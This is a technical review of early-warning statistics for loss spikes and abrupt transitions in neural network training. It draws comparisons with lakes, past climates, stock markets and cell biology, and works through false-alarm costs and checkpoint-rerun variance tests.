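These are statistics of weight updates and routing, so they don't show that activation covariance would have given the same warning. A monitor can detect a fault only if it measures something the fault noticeably changes. Most of the damage was hard to see in the accumulated weights because they still contained everything from earlier training, and activations on a probe set depend on those same weights. A closer counterpart to the successful measure would be the covariance of the change in activations on fixed inputs between checkpoints 500 steps apart. This would also remove the contribution of earlier training, but it remains untested.

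### Did the activations change first?

In *MXNorm*, McLean, Prince and colleagues (2026) looked at activations around a loss spike while testing a faster way to normalize the vectors inside a language model. The method estimates each vector's root mean square from the largest entry in each small block. In an 8-billion-parameter model, one version of the method produced a loss spike early in training, and the run never fully caught up with an ordinary one, finishing with a loss of 2.175 compared with 2.132.

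When the loss spiked, the values of a single unit exploded across all tokens. McLean and colleagues call this outlier a proximal cause of the spike, but it appeared at the same step as the spike began, so it gave no warning. The timing alone also doesn't establish whether the outlier caused the spike or the spike caused the outlier. If the outlier's value varied between tokens, it would have dominated the covariance matrix, as massive activations do, but not before the loss rose.

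They also tracked activations in a 250-million-parameter model that they had set up to spike. The root mean square of the normalized vectors stayed close to 1.0 until the spike and then dipped below it. Normalization is designed to keep this number at 1, so only the raw activations could show growth. At the end of training, the raw activations had a much wider range in the unstable version. Histograms from the end of training can't show whether the range had widened before the spike, which a screen would need to know.

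Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) provide a better case for advance warning in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. They studied the output scores, the numbers from which a language model computes the probability of each possible next token. Adam tends to make the average of these scores drift. This is harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but in 16-bit arithmetic rounding can change them. For example, scores of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. If 1,025 is subtracted from both scores, bfloat16 rounds both results to −1,024, and the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.5.

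Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters for 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered optimal for that size. They varied only the precision of the output layer and counted the runs that failed slowly and for good, after a long stretch of apparently healthy training:

| Output layer | Learning rate 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | not reported | not reported | 0 of 5 |
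| 16-bit arithmetic, 32-bit stored weights | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 16-bit arithmetic and stored weights | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In these slow failures, the output scores grew first. The rounding error, measured by recomputing the scores in 32 bits from the same last-layer activations, then rose by orders of magnitude before the loss rose. The study doesn't report the lead time in steps. The scores also grew in the five 32-bit runs, none of which failed, so an alarm based on score size alone would have been false in all of them. Rounding error can also give false alarms. When Chen and colleagues corrected a separate numerical fault in the loss calculation, five runs with 32-bit stored weights finished without failing, although both the scores and the rounding error kept growing.

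A covariance screen on the hidden layers would probably miss this build-up. In exact arithmetic, the drift in the output weights doesn't alter the gradients that reach the rest of the network, so it doesn't affect the hidden activations until rounding errors become important. A covariance matrix of the output scores would also miss a drift that is the same for every input, because computing a covariance subtracts the mean. Chen and colleagues' analysis suggests a simpler statistic, the average output score divided by the spread of the scores, since relative rounding error rose with this ratio.

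Fast spikes, from which the loss soon recovers, coincided instead with sharp swings in the average output score. The swings did not clearly precede the spikes, and a run that differed only in its seed had no such swings. A few tokens accounted for most of the rise in loss. In the most extreme case, the loss on one token was 610 nats, and replacing the last word before it with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7 nats. A probe set of a few hundred ordinary texts could easily contain none of the contexts that trigger such a failure.

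Chen and colleagues provoked spikes in small models by using learning rates well above normal, and they warn that their findings may not fully apply to spikes that arise naturally in larger models.

### What a false alarm costs

Suppose an operator rents 3,200 GPUs, about the number implied by K2-V2's settings, at $2 per GPU-hour. The cluster costs $6,400 an hour, so a false alarm that pauses the run for ten minutes (an assumed figure) costs about $1,070.

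A missed spike can force a rollback. Huang and colleagues quote a cost of $5.576 million for training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At that price per token, each 33.5-million-token step of K2-Horizon's largest model would cost about $12.60. A rollback of 2,000 steps would waste about $25,000, and one of 4,217 steps, the longest in that model's pretraining, would waste about $53,000.

By these figures, pausing is worthwhile if at least one alarm in 24 prevents a 2,000-step rollback. This sounds easy to achieve, but a screen makes many checks. Over the 210,000 steps of phase 1, checking every 50 steps would mean 4,200 checks:

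| Screen | False alarms | Cost of pauses |
|---|---|---|
| One curve, 1% false alarms per check | 42 | $45,000 |
| 64 independent curves, 1% each | about 1,990 | $2.1 million |

The 29 rollbacks in that phase, at 2,000 steps each, would have cost about $730,000. The screen with 64 curves would therefore lose money even if it prevented all of them. Curves from neighboring layers are correlated, so the actual number of pauses would be smaller, but the operator would still need a much stricter threshold for each curve.

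Most spikes also need no response. Half of the spikes on the final path in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer, and K2-V2's operators rolled back only for wide spikes, because some of these had hurt the model's performance on other tasks. A useful alarm therefore has to predict harmful spikes. The calculation also assumes that the operator can prevent a spike once warned, but Chen and colleagues found that skipping the batches that triggered fast spikes only delayed the spikes.

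A cheaper response is to keep training and save an extra checkpoint at each alarm, so false alarms cost almost nothing. This helps only if the alarm comes early enough to save a healthy checkpoint. At the example's prices, a step takes about seven seconds, so a ten-step warning from the gradient norm would leave just over a minute. That is enough time to save a checkpoint, but it may not be a healthy one. In the episode near step 199,555, restarting from the checkpoint at step 199,500 kept leading back into the spike, and the team had to return to step 196,000 to get past it.

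## How the same tests have fared in ecology, climate science, cell biology and finance

Ecologists have looked for rising variance before collapses since at least 2006, and researchers in other fields have adopted the method. *Learning from the past* (2024) lists reports of rising variance and autocorrelation before transitions in cardiology, climate, engineering and geology, and adds that many limitations have emerged. Most of these have a counterpart in neural network training.

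### Lakes

Carpenter and Brock proposed rising variance as a leading indicator of ecological change in 2006. Lakes became the standard test because theory predicts the kind of transition there that rising variance should precede. Nutrient pollution can turn a clear lake with rooted plants into a murky one full of algae, and the lake may stay murky after the pollution falls again. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, describes an experiment published in 2011, in which Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased predation by fish-eating fish in a Wisconsin lake until the ecosystem shifted. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the shift. This is better evidence than a historical record because the researchers caused the shift themselves and pushed the lake slowly, as the theory requires.

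Ordinary monitoring data gave much weaker results. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined 18 records of plant and animal plankton from nine lakes. Only four contained a shift that looked like the loss of a stable state. The others changed smoothly, jumped for other reasons or didn't change.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether the signals could separate 44 series that led up to such a transition from 242 that did not. They removed trends and seasons with whichever method worked best on the transitioning lakes, so the results are a best case. The most successful approach combined several species and was right with probability 0.59 on monthly data and 0.71 on yearly data. Both 95 percent intervals include 0.5, the value for a coin toss. The classic approach, which follows one species over a rolling window,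 was right with probability 0.29 on yearly data.

A machine-learning model did no better overall, and its errors depended on how its training data had been scaled. On monthly data, one version correctly identified 92 percent of the series with a transition but only 20 percent of those without. The other version correctly identified 12 percent of the series with a transition and 77 percent of those without. On 44 series with a transition and 242 without, the first version would raise about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones, so 17 percent of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15 percent if it raised an alarm for every series.

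O'Brien and colleagues conclude that ecologists should stop relying on the concept of critical transitions, because few of the shifts fit it. The tests' failure is therefore weak evidence against the theory in the cases it covers. It does suggest that most abrupt changes fall outside the theory, and the same may be true in training if many jumps are escapes from saddles. The lake records were also short, with a median of 17 years before the transition.

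### Testing only the systems that collapsed

Many historical tests start from a known collapse and look for a signal before it. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that this can produce signals where none should exist. They simulated a population of n individuals with

birth rate Kn²/(n² + h²) and death rate en + a.

Some populations return to a stable size after small losses but die out if they fall below a threshold. Boettiger and Hastings simulated 1,000 such populations and held the model's parameters constant, so the stable state never weakened. Even so, 266 of them collapsed by chance.

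They used Kendall's tau to measure trends in variance and autocorrelation before each collapse, ending each series while the population was still above the threshold. Rising trends were more common in these series than in the simulations as a whole. A population that collapses by chance must have a quick run of losses, which produces large, correlated deviations in the last window that look like slowing down. Ending the series before these losses would remove the effect, but in real data nobody knows when they begin.

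The fallacy in the title is to confuse the probability of a signal given a collapse with the probability of a collapse given a signal. The first can be high even when the second is low. A historical study of collapses can estimate only the first, but anyone watching a live system needs to know how likely a collapse is once a signal appears.

Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of a system drifting towards a fold, and found no drift in any of the 266 cases. They warn that this method may also be subject to the bias. Experiments with replicates avoid the bias, provided the researchers report every replicate.

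Much of the evidence from neural network training, including the tests by Hennick and Corlouer and by Golwala, has the same weakness. A researcher who trains 100 networks can avoid the bias by applying the screen to all of them, including the runs without a clean jump.

### Collapses without a warning

Hastings and Wysham argued in 2010 that some ecological models can shift without warning because they have no smooth landscape with a valley that could flatten. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found silent collapses even in fairly simple models. If the eigenvector that is losing stability hardly involves the measured variable, that variable's variance hardly changes. For example, if 1 percent of the variable's variance comes from that direction, a tenfold rise in variance along it increases the variable's total variance by only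 9 percent.

The tests can also give false alarms. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) reports that whole classes of systems always show the warning signals although they have no critical transition. A stricter significance test would not prevent these false alarms, because the variance really does rise.

### Past climates and records of changing quality

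Climate scientists cannot rerun the end of an ice age, so they test the signals on sediments, ice cores and old measurements. Dakos and colleagues reported in 2008 that autocorrelation rose before eight ancient climate shifts. Boettiger and Hastings list that study among those open to their objection, because it started from known shifts. They also note that Ditlevsen and Johnsen considered in 2010 whether some past climate transitions happened by chance.

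Changes in the record can also look like slowing down. Older sediment is more compressed, so a sample of fixed thickness averages over more years, which lowers the variance. The variance therefore rises towards the present. Neighboring samples also get closer together in time, so their correlation rises too. Both signals can increase this way even when the climate is not changing.

In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures since 1870 to estimate that the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, would collapse around the middle of this century. Ben-Yami and colleagues objected in 2024 that the uncertainties were too large to predict such a date from historical data. One of their concerns was that the coverage of the measurements had changed over time.

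A simple case shows why coverage matters. Suppose the true temperature has a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.6 throughout, and that more measurements gradually reduce the random error:

| Period | Error variance | Recorded variance | Recorded autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, few measurements | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Late, many measurements | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

The autocorrelation nearly doubles because the data have improved, but the variance falls, which reveals the error. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* recommends checking that both signals show similar trends. That check would catch this error but not the one caused by compressed sediment.

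Neural network training has an advantage here because an analyst who keeps the same probe set, numerical format and recording interval gets a record of constant quality, and can recompute it from saved checkpoints if something has changed.

### Stock markets and growing noise

Growing noise raises variance but not autocorrelation, so we can test whether a restoring force has weakened by comparing the two. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) applied this test to stock markets in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*.

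Guttal and colleagues subtracted a smoothed trend from the daily Dow Jones index and computed variance and autocorrelation over 500-day windows. Variance rose strongly before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, but autocorrelation rose weakly or not at all. Four other American and European indices gave similar results, though the statistical support was weaker for two of them. A simulated system with two stable states behaved the same way when they gradually increased the noise without changing the forces that hold the system in each state. They conclude that the crashes were probably not critical transitions. Smoothing could have removed the slow fluctuations that raise autocorrelation, but they report the same result for a wide range of settings.

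Rising variance might still be a useful alarm, whatever its cause. Guttal and colleagues counted an alarm whenever Kendall's tau exceeded 0.9, and found 16 in 115 years of Dow Jones data. Five came before the four major crashes, four came before smaller crises, and seven were false. Two of the nine correct alarms came three and five years before the crisis, so only seven of the 16 came less than a year before one.

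The result also depended on the choice of variable. Volatility, the variance of daily returns rather than of detrended prices, did not rise consistently in the Dow Jones or the S&P 500 before the 2000 crash.

### Detecting the shape of the rise

The test for accelerating variance by Masuda fits two curves to the variance as a control parameter u changes, a straight line and

V(u) = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b,

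which grows without limit as u approaches the estimated critical value u_c. The method raises an alarm when the second curve fits clearly better, allowing for its extra parameters, at three successive settings. Masuda simulated each system 100 times:

| Simulated system | Transition ahead? | Average Kendall's tau | Runs with an alarm | Alarms with u_c about right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overharvested population | Yes | 0.68 | 99% | 91% |
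| Predator and prey | Yes | 0.74 | 100% | 21% |
| Network of 100 species | Yes | 0.81 | 99% | 55% |
| Steadily growing noise | No | 0.87 | 0% | – |
| Population without a tipping point | No | 0.43 | 0% | – |

"About right" means that the error was at most a tenth of the distance from the starting value to the critical value. Kendall's tau was highest for the system whose noise grew without any transition, so the usual trend test would have given its strongest warning there. Masuda's method raised no false alarms, but the variance in that system rises linearly, which is exactly the alternative included in the method. Noise that grew at an increasing rate would be a harder test. Masuda did not try the method on real data because experimental evidence that variance diverges near tipping points remains limited.

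The curve has an unexpected use in training. In the one-variable model of gradient descent, with curvature h, learning rate η and batch noise s², the exact variance can be rewritten as

V = (s²/h²)[c/(c − η) − 1], where c = 2/h.

This is Masuda's curve with γ = 1 and the learning rate as the control parameter. The method could therefore estimate the learning rate c at which training becomes unstable while the learning rate is still rising. But Masuda used at least eight settings with 100 samples at each, and the estimate would assume that the curvature stays the same.

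Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, used a harder test for false alarms. In their simulations without a transition, the noise rose and then fell during the middle third of the series. In most of the six systems, variance was no better than chance at separating these series from ones that were switching between two states before a transition. A neural network trained on simulated examples did better in all six. On real data it detected the switching in three of five series, including a sediment record of the end of the African Humid Period. All five contained a transition, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

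A learning-rate schedule with a warm-up and a decay can make the variance rise and fall in the same way.

### Whether covariance helps

Yu, MacLaren and Masuda (2025), in *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals*, compared variances with covariances in simulated networks, where each node influences its neighbors. They scored each signal by

d = |μ₁ − μ₂|/√(v₁ + v₂),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are its average values far from the transition and near it, and v₁ and v₂ are its sampling variances. In a chain of four nodes with little noise at the ends, the variances of the two end nodes gave d = 7.77. Adding the covariance between them lowered it to 6.84. Two other small networks and simulations of larger ones led to the same conclusion, that averages of variances work better than averages that include covariances.

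The nodes in the chain influence each other only weakly and each approaches a fold of its own, so their covariances stay small. The result for the chain doesn't necessarily count against tracking covariance in a layer. The earlier example, in which ten units lose stability along one shared direction, is more favorable to covariance, but the gain is still small. With 100 samples, Yu and colleagues' formulas give d = 5.8 for the average of the ten variances and 6.3 for the average of the whole covariance matrix. Covariance may be more useful for showing which units change together than for giving an earlier warning.

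The choice of statistic can matter far more. In *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, Kato and Masuda (2026) simulated oscillators that synchronize once their coupling is strong enough. They applied Masuda's alarm rule to nine networks of 43 to 217 nodes, 100 times each, while observing only three to five nodes. When they used the variance of the observed nodes' overall synchrony, the rule raised an alarm in at most 5 percent of runs. When they used the variance of each node's phase, after subtracting its steady rotation, it raised an alarm in 82 percent of runs with randomly chosen nodes and in 100 percent with the best choice of nodes.

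Kato and Masuda had to simulate the whole network at 90 percent of the critical coupling to find the best nodes, and an operator could do that only by already knowing where the transition lies. Every simulation led to a transition, so they did not test for false alarms. When they observed all the nodes, all three statistics detected the transition in every run. This is encouraging for neural network training, where recording a whole layer is easy.

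### Genes, cells and their counterparts in a network

Measuring the activity of many genes usually destroys the cell, so biologists cannot follow one cell over time. Instead, they compare many cells or tissue samples in nominally the same state and use the variation between them in place of fluctuations over time.

Luonan Chen, Rui Liu and others proposed the dynamical network biomarker in 2012. It is a group of genes that, shortly before a disease sets in, vary more strongly, correlate more closely with each other and correlate less with all other genes. Their index combines the three:

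I = SD_in × PCC_in/PCC_out.

SD_in is the average standard deviation of the genes in the group. PCC_in is the average absolute correlation between pairs of genes in the group, and PCC_out is the average absolute correlation between genes in the group and genes outside it.

If the ten units with a shared soft direction belong to a layer of 100, the layer's average variance rises by only 9 percent. With 100 samples, chance gives unrelated units an average absolute correlation of about 0.08, so the index for the right ten units rises from 1 to about 8, but those ten are hard to find. In *Using Multi-objective Optimization to Identify Dynamical Network Biomarkers as Early-warning Signals*, Vafaee (2016) treats the choice of genes as an optimization problem with several goals. In *Detecting Early Warning Signal of Influenza A Disease*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2018) selected 144 genes and identified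 the seventh time period as the state before the disease.

Such searches can easily succeed by chance. With only five samples, two unrelated genes have an absolute correlation above 0.9 about 3.7 percent of the time. Among 10,000 unrelated genes, nearly two million pairs would exceed that threshold. A group of neural network units chosen this way would need to be tested on data not used to choose it.

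Mojtahedi, Skupin and colleagues (2016), in *Cell Fate Decision as High-Dimensional Critical State Transition*, avoided the search by choosing 17 genes in advance. They measured about 1,600 mouse blood progenitor cells, which can develop into red or white blood cells, on days 0, 1, 3 and 6 after adding growth factors. Their index is

I_C = ⟨|R(gene i, gene j)|⟩/⟨R(cell k, cell l)⟩,

where R is a correlation and the angle brackets denote an average over all pairs. The numerator compares genes across cells and the denominator compares cells across genes. When a stable state weakens, cells should drift apart in a common direction, so that genes become more correlated and cells less so. For example, if the first average rises from 0.10 to 0.19 and the second falls from 0.60 to 0.50, I_C rises from 0.17 to 0.38.

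In the experiment, I_C more than doubled and peaked on day 3, at about the time the two cell types began to separate. A mixture of two types could by itself raise the correlation between genes, but I_C also rose within each of three subpopulations. Mojtahedi and colleagues also looked directly for slow recovery. They isolated cells with unusually low levels of a surface protein and measured how long the normal range of levels took to return. It took five to six days in untreated cells and at least nine after one day of treatment. They acknowledge that the treatment could have delayed recovery for other reasons.

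Two later studies found high values of the index in cells that had not yet committed to a type. *Zebrafish neuromesodermal progenitors undergo a critical state transition in vivo* reports the highest value in uncommitted cells. *Global genome decompaction leads to stochastic activation of gene expression* reports a sharp rise in human blood-forming cells from both donors, but it counts only correlations above 0.70, which restricts the index to values between 0.70 and 1.43. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* (Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves, 2023) notes that researchers still disagree about whether such signals can be extracted from biological experiments.

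In a neural network, units would take the place of genes in both indices. The counterpart of a cell is less obvious:

| A cell or tissue sample becomes | What the index would measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A probe input at one checkpoint | How differently the network treats its inputs | The inputs differ by design |
| A training step, with one input | Fluctuations over time | Steady learning looks like fluctuation |
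| A run with another seed, with one input | Differences between solutions | Units do not correspond between runs |
| A rerun from the same checkpoint, with one input | How strongly training corrects a disturbance | Each rerun takes compute |

Probe inputs are the easiest substitute for cells, but they change the meaning of the index because the cells in the experiment were meant to be copies of one another. Reruns come closest to being copies. With any of these choices, a massive activation could dominate the correlations between whole activation vectors and push the denominator of I_C towards 1.

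Nobody appears to have applied either index to a network in training. The closest study is *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, which tracks correlations between units in small networks that classify digits. The overall correlation shifted sharply within the first 100 steps, while the loss fell from above 2.2 to below 0.4, so the signal accompanied the fastest learning rather than preceding it. *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (2026) borrows from the analysis of brain recordings, treating layers as electrodes and epochs as moments in time.

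### What training has that the other fields lack

The fields differ most in how often researchers can observe the same event:

| Field | Data | Repeats | Constant noise? | Can researchers rerun the event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakes | Monthly or yearly plankton counts | A few lakes, each with one history | No, weather and nutrients vary | Only in large experiments |
| Past climate | Sediments, ice and old measurements | A handful of shifts | Unknown, and data quality changes | No |
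| Cell biology | Gene activity, once per cell | Hundreds of cells per time point | Unknown, treatment may change it | Yes, with new cells |
| Finance | Daily prices | Four major crashes in a century | No, it seems to grow before crashes | No |
| Network training | Activations on fixed inputs at any step | As many runs as the budget allows | No, the schedule changes it | Yes, from a checkpoint |

A researcher who saves the weights, the optimizer's state and the position in the training data can restart training from the same point as many times as needed, though repeating a run exactly also requires doing the arithmetic in the same order. Ecologists and economists cannot return a lake or a market to an earlier state in this way.

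Engineers deliberately change the conditions during neural network training, most often by adjusting the learning rate. This makes the tests harder to interpret, because fluctuations can grow or shrink whether or not a transition is near.

Reruns offer a way around this. The analyst restarts 20 copies from a checkpoint at a fixed learning rate, gives each copy different batches, and measures how far their activations on the same inputs spread apart. A trend that all the copies share does not contribute to this spread. In the one-variable model, with noise σ² and restoring force k, the variance between copies after t steps is

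(σ²/(2k))(1 − exp(−2kt)).

It grows by about σ² per step at first and levels off at σ²/(2k), so the early growth shows the noise and the later level shows the restoring force:

| Situation | Variance after 10 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| σ² = 1, k = 0.01 | 9 | 50 |
| Noise ten times as strong | 91 | 500 |
| Restoring force a tenth as strong | 10 | 432 |

After 1,000 steps, stronger noise and a weaker restoring force look almost the same, which is the problem Guttal and colleagues faced with market variance. After 10 steps, they differ ninefold. To compare checkpoints from different parts of the schedule, the analyst would use the same learning rate for all the copies, although changing the rate abruptly also disturbs the network. Running twenty copies for 1,000 steps each takes 20,000 steps per checkpoint, or 14 percent of a full Pythia run. That is practical for a small model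 but probably not for a large one, except at a few checkpoints where a test that needs less compute has already found signs of a transition.
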